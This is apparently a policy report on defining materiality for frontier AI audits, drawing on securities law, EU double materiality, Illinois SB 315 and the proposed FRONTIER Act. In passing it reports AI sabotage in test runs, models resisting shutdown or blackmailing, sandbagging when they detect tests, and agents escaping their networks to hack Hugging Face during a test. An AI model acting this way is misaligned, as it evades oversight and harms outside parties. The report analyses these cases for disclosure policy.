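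A warning sign can also be material when the statistical evidence for it is weak. Matrixx Initiatives did not disclose reports that its Zicam nasal sprays, which brought in 70% of its product revenues, had caused users to lose their sense of smell, according to Davis Polk's *Decision in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano Rejects Bright-Line Rule*. The company issued a press release suggesting that studies had ruled out a link, though it had carried out none, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright-Line Test for Materiality*. Matrixx argued that such reports could not be material until there were enough of them to be statistically significant, meaning unlikely to have arisen by chance. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in March 2011, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. It looked instead to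 the "source, content, and context" of the reports, as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. Companies still need not disclose every complaint, and statistical significance remains relevant.

Safety tests on AI models often produce small numbers. Suppose a new model sabotages its task in 3 of 500 runs and its predecessor did so in none of 500. If the two models were equally prone to sabotage, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so it is not significant by the usual 5% standard. Three acts of sabotage could still matter a great deal to a customer who plans to let the model work unsupervised.

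A company may be free to keep quiet even about a material fact. Macquarie Infrastructure owned storage terminals whose largest product was high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 a UN agency adopted a rule that would restrict this business from 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss it in its filings, according to Inside Class Actions' *Supreme Court Rejects Pure Omission Claims Under SEC Rule 10b-5* (2024). Investors sued under Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them on this point in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), holding that failing to disclose something another SEC rule requires cannot support such a suit unless the omission makes one of the company's statements misleading. Investors can still sue over such half-truths, as Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Supreme Court Rules that MD&A Omission Does Not Give Rise* points out.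 The SEC can also punish the omission, and section 11 lets buyers sue when a registration statement lacks a required fact.

An AI disclosure law that banned only misleading statements would therefore favour the developer that publishes least. A company could stay silent about the theft of its model's weights if it had never mentioned security, but not if it had boasted about it. Legislators can prevent this by specifying what the summary must cover and penalising omissions directly.

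### Why 5% is not enough

Accountants often treat an error of less than 5% of profit as immaterial. In the late 1990s Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, complained that some companies exploited this habit by deliberately recording errors below a percentage ceiling and then excusing them as too small to matter, according to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*.

The SEC's staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99) in 1999, which is guidance without the force of a commission rule. The staff accept a 5% threshold as a first step in judging materiality, but not as a substitute for looking at the circumstances. In one example, errors inflate a company's profit by 4%, and the staff reject the idea that managers can treat the errors as immaterial just because they fall below 5%.

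A small error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, masks a trend, or hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts. It may also be material if it affects the company's compliance with regulations or loan terms, increases managers' bonuses, or conceals something unlawful. Suppose that analysts expect the toolmaker to earn $100 million and it really earns $99.5 million. An error that adds $500,000 is only about 0.5% of profit, but it hides the shortfall. Intent is also evidence of materiality, since managers who falsify a figure presumably believe that investors care about it. Managers and auditors must consider errors both individually and together, as they do with control failures.

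Companies can exploit a materiality standard based on judgement as well as one based on percentages. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson examined letters in which companies defended themselves to the SEC over accounting errors. In most cases, managers called the error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin and in more than one period. They usually admitted this and argued that other circumstances made the error immaterial. The letters show that managers who may weigh all the circumstances can usually find some that favour not reporting. They do not show how common the practice is, because the SEC had already questioned these companies.

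One of the staff's remarks fits AI badly. Quoting older accounting guidance, they note that people may tolerate larger errors in figures that nobody can measure precisely. This is reasonable for the likely cost of a lawsuit. But estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of ten, so this approach would allow the most leeway on a risk that readers especially need to be warned about.

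The staff also left open whether an event can be material to investors for non-financial reasons. European law counts harm to other people as material in its own right.

### Double materiality

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 requires companies to report both how environmental and social matters affect their business and how their business affects people and the environment. Lawyers call this *double materiality*. A matter that is important in either way belongs in the report. For example, if a factory pollutes a river, the pollution can be material even if the company never pays for it.

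Under the detailed standards that the European Commission adopted in 2023, companies judge the harm they do by its severity, which depends on how grave it is, how many people it affects and how hard it would be to put right. For harm that has not happened yet, they also consider likelihood, but the severity of a potential human rights violation may take precedence over its likelihood. A grave but unlikely harm is therefore harder to dismiss than it would be in a calculation of expected profit.

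Critics objected to the cost, and the EU has since exempted most of the companies it first meant to cover. In 2025 it gave companies that had not yet begun reporting two more years. In December 2025 negotiators agreed to require reports only from companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover, and this became law in early 2026. The original directive had used 250 employees as one of its size tests. The EU also dropped a plan to move from limited to reasonable assurance. EFRAG, the body that drafts the standards, proposed cutting the number of required data points by about 60%.

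The EU kept double materiality when it made these cuts, which suggests that it objected more to the burden of reporting on dozens of subjects than to making companies report harm to outsiders. A rule for AI could keep the half of double materiality that covers harm to outsiders and limit it to catastrophic risk. The European standards would need changes to serve this purpose, because they have no topic for AI catastrophes and rely on companies to add risks specific to themselves.

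### A one-in-a-thousand chance

Suppose a developer makes $10 billion in profit a year. Its analysts estimate a 0.1% chance each year that its model will help someone cause $1 billion of damage to other people's property.

Expected damage: 0.001 × $1,000,000,000 = $1,000,000

Threshold at 5% of profit: 0.05 × $10,000,000,000 = $500,000,000

The expected damage is one five-hundredth of the threshold. The chance of the incident would have to rise to 50% a year for the expected damage to reach the threshold, even if the developer paid for all of it. If courts made the developer pay only a tenth, the incident would cost it $100 million, which would be below the threshold even after the incident had happened. Yet most US AI laws and bills treat damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic.

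| Test | What it would require in this example |
|---|---|
| 5% rule of thumb | Nothing |
| Reasonable investor, with probability weighed against magnitude | Probably nothing on these figures alone |
| SAB 99 | Nothing about the risk itself, because the bulletin deals with errors in the accounts |
| Double materiality | Probably disclosure, because severe harm to outsiders counts |
| Catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, if the damage just exceeds $1 billion and a 0.1% chance counts as "material" |

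*Basic* could still require disclosure, because it measures magnitude by the effect on the company, which may far exceed the damage to property. Suppose investors value the developer at $300 billion, and regulators would respond to the incident by forcing it to withdraw its model, halving that value. The magnitude would then be $150 billion. At a probability of 0.1%, the expected loss is $150 million, which many investors might consider unimportant. If new tests raised the probability to 2%, the expected loss would be $3 billion, which would be hard to call immaterial.

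The company's earlier statements also matter. If it had told the public that the model gives attackers no meaningful help, its analysts' estimate would contradict that claim, and investors might care more about the contradiction than about the $1 million. If it had said nothing on the subject, *Macquarie* would probably protect it from a suit under Rule 10b-5.

SAB 99 could apply if the safety problem led to an error in the developer's financial statements. Suppose the developer pays a $1 million penalty for breaking a safety law and records it as a consulting fee. The penalty is only 0.01% of profit, but the error could still be material under SAB 99 because it hides a violation, or if it protects executives' bonuses that depend on compliance.

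A risk that is small for each company can be large across all of them. If ten developers each had an independent 0.1% chance a year of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident within a decade would be about 9.5%. Each developer could still honestly tell its investors that its own share of the risk was minor.

Under the bill in the last row of the table, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the losses that count are almost the opposite of those that count under securities law. Its definition of property excludes any fall in the value of shares, so a collapse in a developer's stock price would not count towards the $1 billion. The bill also covers only a "foreseeable and material risk" and does not define "material" in that phrase. Elsewhere it weighs the probability and magnitude of a model's catastrophic risks against those of its benefits, again without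 giving a minimum probability. A developer could accept the 0.1% estimate and still argue that a chance that small is not material. Regulators could settle the argument by publishing a minimum probability for each size of harm, or by stating that any credible route to harm on this scale is material.

### What developers tell their investors

Developers that sell shares to the public have to apply the investor test to themselves. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, listed in June 2026, and about 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus covered risk factors (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). Anthropic announced on June 1 that it had filed a confidential draft (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI also filed confidentially that month, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has signalled that it will not go ahead for now (Los Angeles Times, 2026,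 *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*).

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26, 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages, and Anthropic acknowledges that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company warns that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and build safeguards. It calls the release of a model a matter of judgement, and says it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will identify every capability it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The filing also covers past events, including a Chinese state-sponsored group's use of Anthropic's coding tool against roughly 30 targets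 in 2025.

These admissions go well beyond what most companies tell investors. But Anthropic repeatedly describes harm to the public in terms of harm to its business. It warns that failing to keep pace with its own models could lead to safety incidents and regulation and "could adversely affect our business", in a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Securities law encourages this wording, since a risk factor is supposed to explain what could hurt the investment.

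Even a perfectly informed investor may have no use for a warning about the most extreme risks. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. Investors choose between assets, and a disaster that destroys all of them gives no reason to prefer one over another. Under a strict investor test, a risk could therefore become less relevant once it was large enough to kill the investors too.

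Readers disagree about how candid the prospectus is. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the risk it describes is "not an ordinary technology risk". thezvi thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly, and surrounds the useful parts with boilerplate. The page count is weak evidence of candor, because most of the 93 pages could concern ordinary matters such as chip supplies and competition.

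By thezvi's reading, Anthropic accepts outside evaluators working inside the company but wants any slowing of AI development to apply across the industry. In the September draft, it also conceded that models may recognise when they are being tested, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. Wang and Soni found no figure in that draft for safety research spending, although Anthropic had said elsewhere that safety took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week. An auditor could check the 6% figure and describe how far models' ability to recognise tests undermined particular results. The accountants' opinion in a prospectus covers the accounts but not the risk factors.

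Anthropic's accounts also show that a percentage of profit can be a poor materiality threshold. The company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. About $72 billion of the loss came from accounting adjustments to convertible notes and similar instruments, which grew more costly on paper as the company became more valuable. Five per cent of the whole loss is about $4 billion, five per cent of the loss without those adjustments is about $400 million, and five per cent of revenue is about $800 million. The threshold varies tenfold with the choice of base, and none of these figures reflects how dangerous the models are.

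### Candidate tests for AI

A materiality test for AI audits has to replace the reasonable investor with someone else, and money with some other measure of importance. Two cases help compare the options. In one, new tests lead a developer's analysts to raise their estimate of the annual probability of a catastrophic incident from 0.1% to 0.3%. In the other, an intruder copies part of a model's weights, but no harm has followed yet.

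Under one possible standard, the developer would report any important departure from its own published framework, which is close to the "material deviations" wording in some statutes. The auditor decides by comparing what staff did with what the developer promised in the framework. But the developer can keep its promises vague or change them before the audit.

Frameworks change quickly. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026, Version 3.1 on April 2, and Version 3.4 on July 8. Frequent revision may simply mean that a company is learning, but an auditor doing an annual review would have to apply several versions and identify which one governed each decision. The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change to their framework, which would expose any attempt to weaken it quietly. The tripled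 estimate would go unreported if the framework set no limit on the risk. The theft would count only if the auditor could trace it to a broken security commitment.

**A change in risk tier.** Many developers sort their models into tiers by dangerous capability and promise stricter safeguards for higher tiers. A move from one tier to the next is easy to report and understand. The developer usually decides whether a model has moved, because it draws the boundaries and runs the tests, although an auditor could repeat some of the tests. A developer that wants to avoid a report can use weak tests, stop testing just short of the threshold, or redraw the tiers. Levitt objected to the percentage ceiling for the same reason. Even a developer acting in good faith may get the wrong result if the model performs below its ability when it detects a test.

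The SEC's staff thought investors would want to know if managers habitually kept misstatements just below a threshold. An AI rule could likewise require developers to report results close to a boundary, along with any change to the boundary itself. Developers still wouldn't have to report the tripled estimate if both figures fell within the same tier, or the theft, because it wouldn't change the tier.

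Defining a material finding as one that would alter a deployment decision comes closest to the test in *TSC*, because it ties importance to a real choice. The effect depends heavily on whose choice it is. If the law used the choice of the developer's own managers, a company determined to launch whatever the auditor found would never have a material finding, so the least careful developers would report the least.

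*TSC* avoids this problem because its test uses a hypothetical reasonable person and doesn't require proof that the decision would have changed. An AI version could cover any finding that a careful person would probably consider important when deciding whether to release the model, restrict it or add safeguards. It should also apply to decisions about internal use, since a dangerous model may do harm before any customer sees it. The FRONTIER Act already requires frameworks to address internal use. Both the tripled estimate and the theft would probably meet this test.

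The auditor would have to make this judgement. The letters that Acito and colleagues studied show the risk of leaving it to managers. But a developer's staff know the model better than the auditor, and can argue that each fault is harmless because some other safeguard would catch it. As with accounting errors, the auditor should have to consider the faults together, because two faults that are harmless alone may together defeat every safeguard.

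**A fixed list of reportable facts.** Legislators or a regulator would decide in advance what always counts, and the auditor would only have to establish whether it had happened. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "critical safety incident" could serve as a starting point. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
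- loss of control of a model
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

The list would include the theft even if the developer thought it harmless, but would leave out the tripled estimate because nothing has happened yet. The Supreme Court's objection in *Basic*, that a fixed rule includes too much or too little, applies here on both counts. "Unauthorised access" could include an employee who opens the wrong folder, while a new kind of danger will be missing until somebody adds it.

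A list of reportable events could also lead to disputes over what its terms mean. The bill does not define "loss of control", and the scope of its exception for tests could be contested. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, while looking for the answers to a test, exploited software flaws to escape their networks and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. OpenAI disclosed the attack, but a more reluctant company might argue that the exception applied because a cyber test is meant to provoke hacking, even though no test called for an attack on an outside company. Developers can also avoid learning about incidents they would have to report. A company that keeps no record of who opens its model weights will not know of any unauthorised access, so the duty to report has to include adequate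 monitoring.

A fixed list combined with the deployment test looks better than any one rule. The list requires auditors to report facts that nobody should have discretion to leave out, which could include changes of tier and important departures from the framework. The auditor's judgement covers dangers that the drafters did not foresee. US securities law already works roughly this way. Companies must promptly report specified events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, in addition to their general duty not to mislead investors. The weak point is the auditor's discretion to leave a finding out of the public summary. Auditors could record in the full report each serious finding that they judged immaterial, with their reasons, so that a regulator could compare those judgements across developers.

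## What current laws and bills require an AI audit report to say

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first US law to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the result. It lists seven things the auditor must put in the report. The FRONTIER Act would copy most of that list into federal law and add a tougher assessment for the largest developers. Both texts limit parts of the report to "material" problems without defining the term, so auditors would have to decide what counts.

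### The Illinois list

The Illinois law, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits begin a year later. The audits apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

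The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage of qualified auditors, because accountants may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

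The auditor's report must contain:

1. whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the requirements
2. any material deviations, with an explanation, the reason for each, and recommendations for improvement
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them real authority
4. the names of the people who worked on the audit
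5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
6. the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed
7. the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results

A reader of this report would know who did the work, what conflicts they had and who vouches for the conclusion. But the auditor does not have to state the period covered, the models examined, the level of assurance or any scope limitations. For example, a developer might let the auditor read its policies and test summaries but refuse to hand over the logs of its biological weapons tests. The auditor could then accurately describe the information reviewed as "policies and test summaries" without disclosing that it had asked for the logs and been refused.

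The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". An Illinois auditor could therefore argue that missing evidence should lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, as it does in accounting. But the legislators did not name a set of standards, and nobody has yet written a generally accepted one for frontier models, so a developer could argue that neither is required.

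Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. For security reasons, the developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid notes or copies. An auditor working under these restrictions may find it hard to keep the evidence behind a conclusion, and another auditor would struggle to repeat the work.

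The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report and a "high-level summary of the audit findings". The Act does not specify what the summary must contain or require the auditor to approve it. A developer could probably comply with a few favourable paragraphs, although readers could check these against the redacted report.

### How much the Illinois auditor has to check

Law firms disagree about whether the audit required by Illinois SB 315 covers the whole Act or only part of it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an audit of compliance with "the Act's obligations". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) and Latham & Watkins also treat the audit as covering the whole Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* limits it to the Act's "framework requirements". Wilson Sonsini also limits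 it to those requirements, but adds that the auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with "the law".

The statute supports neither reading exactly. The auditor examines compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section is titled "Frontier AI framework", which may explain the narrower reading, but it also contains several duties beyond the framework.

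| Duty | Where it appears | Within the audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Section 10(a) | Yes |
| Review the framework every year and justify material changes | Section 10(b) | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Section 10(c) | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Section 10(e) | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Section 10(f) | Yes |
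| Explain redactions and keep the original text | Section 10(g) | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Section 15 | No |
| File a statement of ownership and pay fees | Section 18 | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | Section 20 | No |

The duty not to mislead makes this audit much broader than a check on the framework. If a developer claims in a system card that its model gives no real help to someone building a biological weapon, the auditor has to consider whether the claim is materially false or misleading. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances, so the auditor would also have to look at what the developer's staff knew when they made the claim. This comes close to the verification of claims that Brundage and colleagues recommend, which an auditor who followed the narrower reading could skip.

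Incident reporting is a surprising omission, though a smaller one than the table suggests. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and Section 10 requires the developer to follow it. An auditor could therefore report that staff had ignored the developer's incident procedures, but would not have to check whether the developer reported incidents to the state by the legal deadline. Illinois also defines an incident more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act does, because the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

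Section 17 of the Act gives some support to the broader reading. It lets the state accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own, but only if that law requires equivalent audits of catastrophic risk assessments and "critical safety incident reporting". The legislators may therefore have believed that their own audit covered incident reporting too. A court would probably still follow the specific words of the audit clause. If the developer agreed to the extra work, an auditor could avoid the problem by examining all the duties and labelling the extra ones as outside the required scope.

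### The federal compliance audit

Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is still a bill. If both chambers have not passed it when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and a member of the next Congress would have to reintroduce it.

Its compliance audit, in section 4(c), would apply to frontier developers that, over the past 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This test would cover a heavily funded company that sells too little to meet the Illinois revenue threshold.

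The federal auditor's report would contain the same seven items as the Illinois report, in almost the same words. The main difference is that an Illinois auditor judges the developer against the duties in Section 10, while the federal auditor would judge it only against its own frontier AI framework. The federal audit would therefore not cover the accuracy of a transparency report unless the developer's framework covered it.

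The federal bill is stronger in two other respects. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer would have less freedom to choose its criteria. It would also give the auditor a right to timely access to staff and systems as well as documents. An auditor who can question engineers and inspect a security system directly is more likely to notice when practice differs from policy.

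Illinois might not accept this federal audit in place of its own. The federal auditor would look at incident handling only as far as the framework described it, and would not have to check the developer's reports to the government. If the Illinois agency that administers the law decided that this fell short of Section 17, developers would need two overlapping audits. California and New York also allow some compliance through federal rules, but they do not require those rules to include an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

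Neither Illinois nor the federal bill defines "substantially complied", although every audit report would have to address it. Suppose a developer keeps 39 of the 40 commitments in its framework. An auditor who counts commitments would call that substantial compliance. But if the broken commitment was to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, an auditor who considers the framework's purpose might conclude the opposite. Two developers with the same record could receive different conclusions, and readers would have to study the listed deviations to find out why.

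### The federal test of adequacy

The bill would require a second examination of "very large" frontier developers, which it defines as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. Under section 5, the IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for models that only the developer's own staff use. It would report at least every six months.

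| Content of the report | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has the developer substantially complied with Section 10? | Has it substantially complied with its own framework? | Does it reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level? |
| Problems found | Material deviations | Material deviations | Any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" |
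| Recommendations | How to improve compliance | How to improve compliance | Corrective actions needed to reach an acceptable level |
| Methods and information reviewed | Required | Required | Required |
| Period covered | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Limits on what the auditor could examine | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Conflicts of interest | Procedures and any conflicts | Procedures and any conflicts | A certificate that there are none |
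| What the signature certifies | The results | The results | Accuracy, no material omissions, qualifications, independence and compliance with the regulations |

The IVO's report would be much closer to a financial audit report than the report from either compliance audit is. In particular, an IVO that could not see the biological test logs would have to disclose this. The compliance audits could easily adopt the same requirement, since the auditor would only have to write down something it already knows.

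The standard of adequacy is harder to apply. The U.S. House bill treats mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Suppose a model brings its users $20 billion a year in benefits and could cause an incident that kills 1,000 people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the incident would cost $10 billion.

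Expected harm at a 0.1% annual chance: 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

Expected harm at a 50% annual chance: 0.5 × $10 billion = $5 billion

Expected harm if the incident is certain: 1 × $10 billion = $10 billion

An IVO that only compared expected values would find the mitigation acceptable in all three cases, including the one in which 1,000 people were certain to die every year. The definition permits this comparison, but the bill does not require it, and an IVO could give much more weight to deaths than to profits. The definition also does not require an IVO to consider whether a cheap safeguard would have removed most of the danger. The Under Secretary could correct these gaps when setting minimum requirements for assessments. Otherwise, two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they valued its benefits differently, and the bill would not expressly require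 them to publish those values.

"Material weakness" is also missing from the bill's 22 definitions, though the bill defines the similar phrases "material modification" and "substantial modification". An IVO would need a different definition from the accounting one, which concerns misstatements, because a frontier developer's safeguards are meant to prevent disasters. The new definition could be a reasonable possibility that the safeguards would fail to prevent a catastrophic incident. But "reasonable possibility" would also need defining, because a chance that seems remote to an accountant may be unacceptable when thousands of lives are at stake.

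The bill also loses the main benefit of the accounting term "material weakness", which separates the problems a company must publish from those it may keep internal. An IVO would have to report any failure or deficiency, whether or not it was a material weakness.

IVOs would have a strong incentive to report too much. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO could show that it had identified the weakness in a report and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This would discourage IVOs from hiding problems, but it would also encourage them to list every conceivable one. Without severity grades, a reader could not easily pick out the serious findings.

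After the IVO reports, the developer tells the IVO what actions it will take on the recommendations, and the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. The developer then sends the Under Secretary a summary of the key findings. The summary must cover whether the developer followed its framework, any significant concerns about the adequacy of its safeguards, and the IVO's opinion on the planned actions.

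The bill requires those contents only in a document sent to an official who already has the IVO's report, though they would also make a reasonable public summary. The public would receive a redacted copy of the report and another "high-level summary" with no required contents. The IVO gives its opinion on the developer's fixes after finishing the report, so the developer could publish everything the bill requires without revealing that the IVO considered those fixes inadequate.

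The same problem arises when new information invalidates an IVO's earlier finding that a developer's safeguards were acceptable. The IVO must send the government and the developer a supplemental report, but the duty to publish covers only regular reports, so the favourable finding could stay on the developer's website, uncorrected, until the next regular report.

### False statements and fines

The developer's published summary is the document most likely to mislead. For example, an auditor might find that a developer skipped a promised safety test on one of its four models, and the developer might still write in its summary that it followed its framework for all of them.

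This would probably break the law in Illinois. Section 10(f) forbids a large frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, wherever it makes the statement. The developer would find it hard to claim the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, because it would already have the auditor's finding.

The federal rule on false statements, in section 4(e), applies only to the transparency report that accompanies a new model, and only to statements that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading. It does not cover the audit report or the summary. A prosecutor could argue that a false summary is not a summary of the findings, so the developer has failed to publish what the bill requires. This argument might work against an outright lie, but it would be weaker against an accurate summary that left out the worst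 finding.

The rules for IVO assessments have the same gap. An IVO may not knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission in its reports, and a developer may not make one in the report it sends to the Under Secretary. Neither rule mentions the developer's public summary. The drafters could close both gaps by extending the ban to any public statement about an audit or assessment.

Developers would have far more reason to take the federal bill's fines seriously than those in Illinois, because the federal bill would count each day as a separate violation. The Illinois Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or $3 million about every 48 minutes. The federal bill would allow up to $1 million per violation, so a developer that went a year without a required audit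 could owe $365 million.

In Illinois, a developer can also be fined for failing to follow its own framework, so the auditor may be gathering evidence against its client. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and be used as evidence in litigation, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in the process. These risks give developers good reason to argue with the auditor over whether each deviation was material, or to promise less in the framework. Illinois does not let private citizens sue for violations of the Act.

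### Who answers for a bad assessment

The Illinois penalties apply to developers, and the Act sets no fine for an auditor who certifies false results. It does not protect auditors from other laws, so an auditor could still, in principle, face a claim for fraud or negligence. The Act does not specify who would inspect the auditors' work.

The federal bill would go much further and give IVOs almost complete immunity. A licensed IVO could not be sued under federal or state law for any loss connected to a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's "willful misconduct". The bill borrows its definition from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. To meet it, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, without justification, and in disregard of a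 known or obvious risk that made harm highly probable.

The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand documents from the IVO until a court had dealt with any early motion to dismiss. An IVO that had followed the bill and the regulations could not be liable. The section sets no fine for an IVO that lies in a report, though the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence for breaking the bill's rules.

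Some limit on liability is probably necessary, because without it few qualified groups might apply for a licence. A small organisation could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might struggle to insure against one. Accountants also worry about lawsuits, but errors in company accounts rarely cause deaths.

However, this immunity also covers knowing misrepresentations. If an IVO knowingly hid a weakness and attackers then used the model to destroy $2 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could recover nothing from the IVO. To avoid liability, an accountant whose audited figures prove wrong in a share offering has to show that it investigated reasonably, whereas the IVO would only have to show that nobody was hurt. Congress could keep the protection for careless errors and remove it for knowing misrepresentations, which the bill already forbids.

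### Other US rules, the White House accord and the EU code

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the same companies but don't require an audit. They require a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. Latham & Watkins calls this a "self-described policy commitment". A developer can describe a very limited role for third parties and still comply.

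California has also begun to regulate auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the state enacted two laws in 2026. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to develop standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered auditors from offering AI audits. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws and contributed to the debates on both. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. California will still not require audits. Illinois does, but it has no register or standards for auditors, so an auditor there could use California's standards if they are completed.

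President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Because the accord is voluntary, a company that dismissed its auditor or kept the findings private would face no legal penalty under it.

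The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Independent evaluators often test the models, but the developer writes the report.

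| Rule | Status | Requires an audit? | Requires publication? | Prescribes the audit report's contents? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | Summary and redacted report | Yes, seven items | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill | Yes, every year | Summary and redacted report | Yes, seven items | $1 million per violation per day |
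| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Bill | Yes, at least every six months | Summary and redacted report | Yes, in more detail | $1 million per violation per day |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Framework and transparency reports | No | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted in 2026 | No, they regulate auditors | No duty on developers to publish audits | Not yet; SB 813 working groups will develop standards | Not comparable |
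| New York RAISE Act | Law; in force from January 2027 | No | Framework and transparency reports | No | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Promised, but not legally required | No legal duty | No legal requirement | None |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | No, but outside evaluators in many cases | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | No, only those of the developer's own report | None under the code; fines under the AI Act |

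## What the summary should say about the audit itself

The Illinois law leaves out several facts that readers need to judge how far to trust an audit. The table lists seven fields that would supply them, with sample entries for an imaginary developer.

| Field | Informative entry | Evasive entry |
|---|---|---|
| Period and models | January 1 to December 31, 2028; models A and B with their public safeguards, and model C, which only staff use; model D excluded because it was still in training | "Our current models" |
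| Criteria | Version 4 of the developer's framework until June 30 and version 5 afterwards | "Internal policies and industry best practice" |
| Access | Test results, safeguard code and 31 private staff interviews; the developer refused to share logs of its biological weapons tests, citing security | "The developer cooperated fully" |
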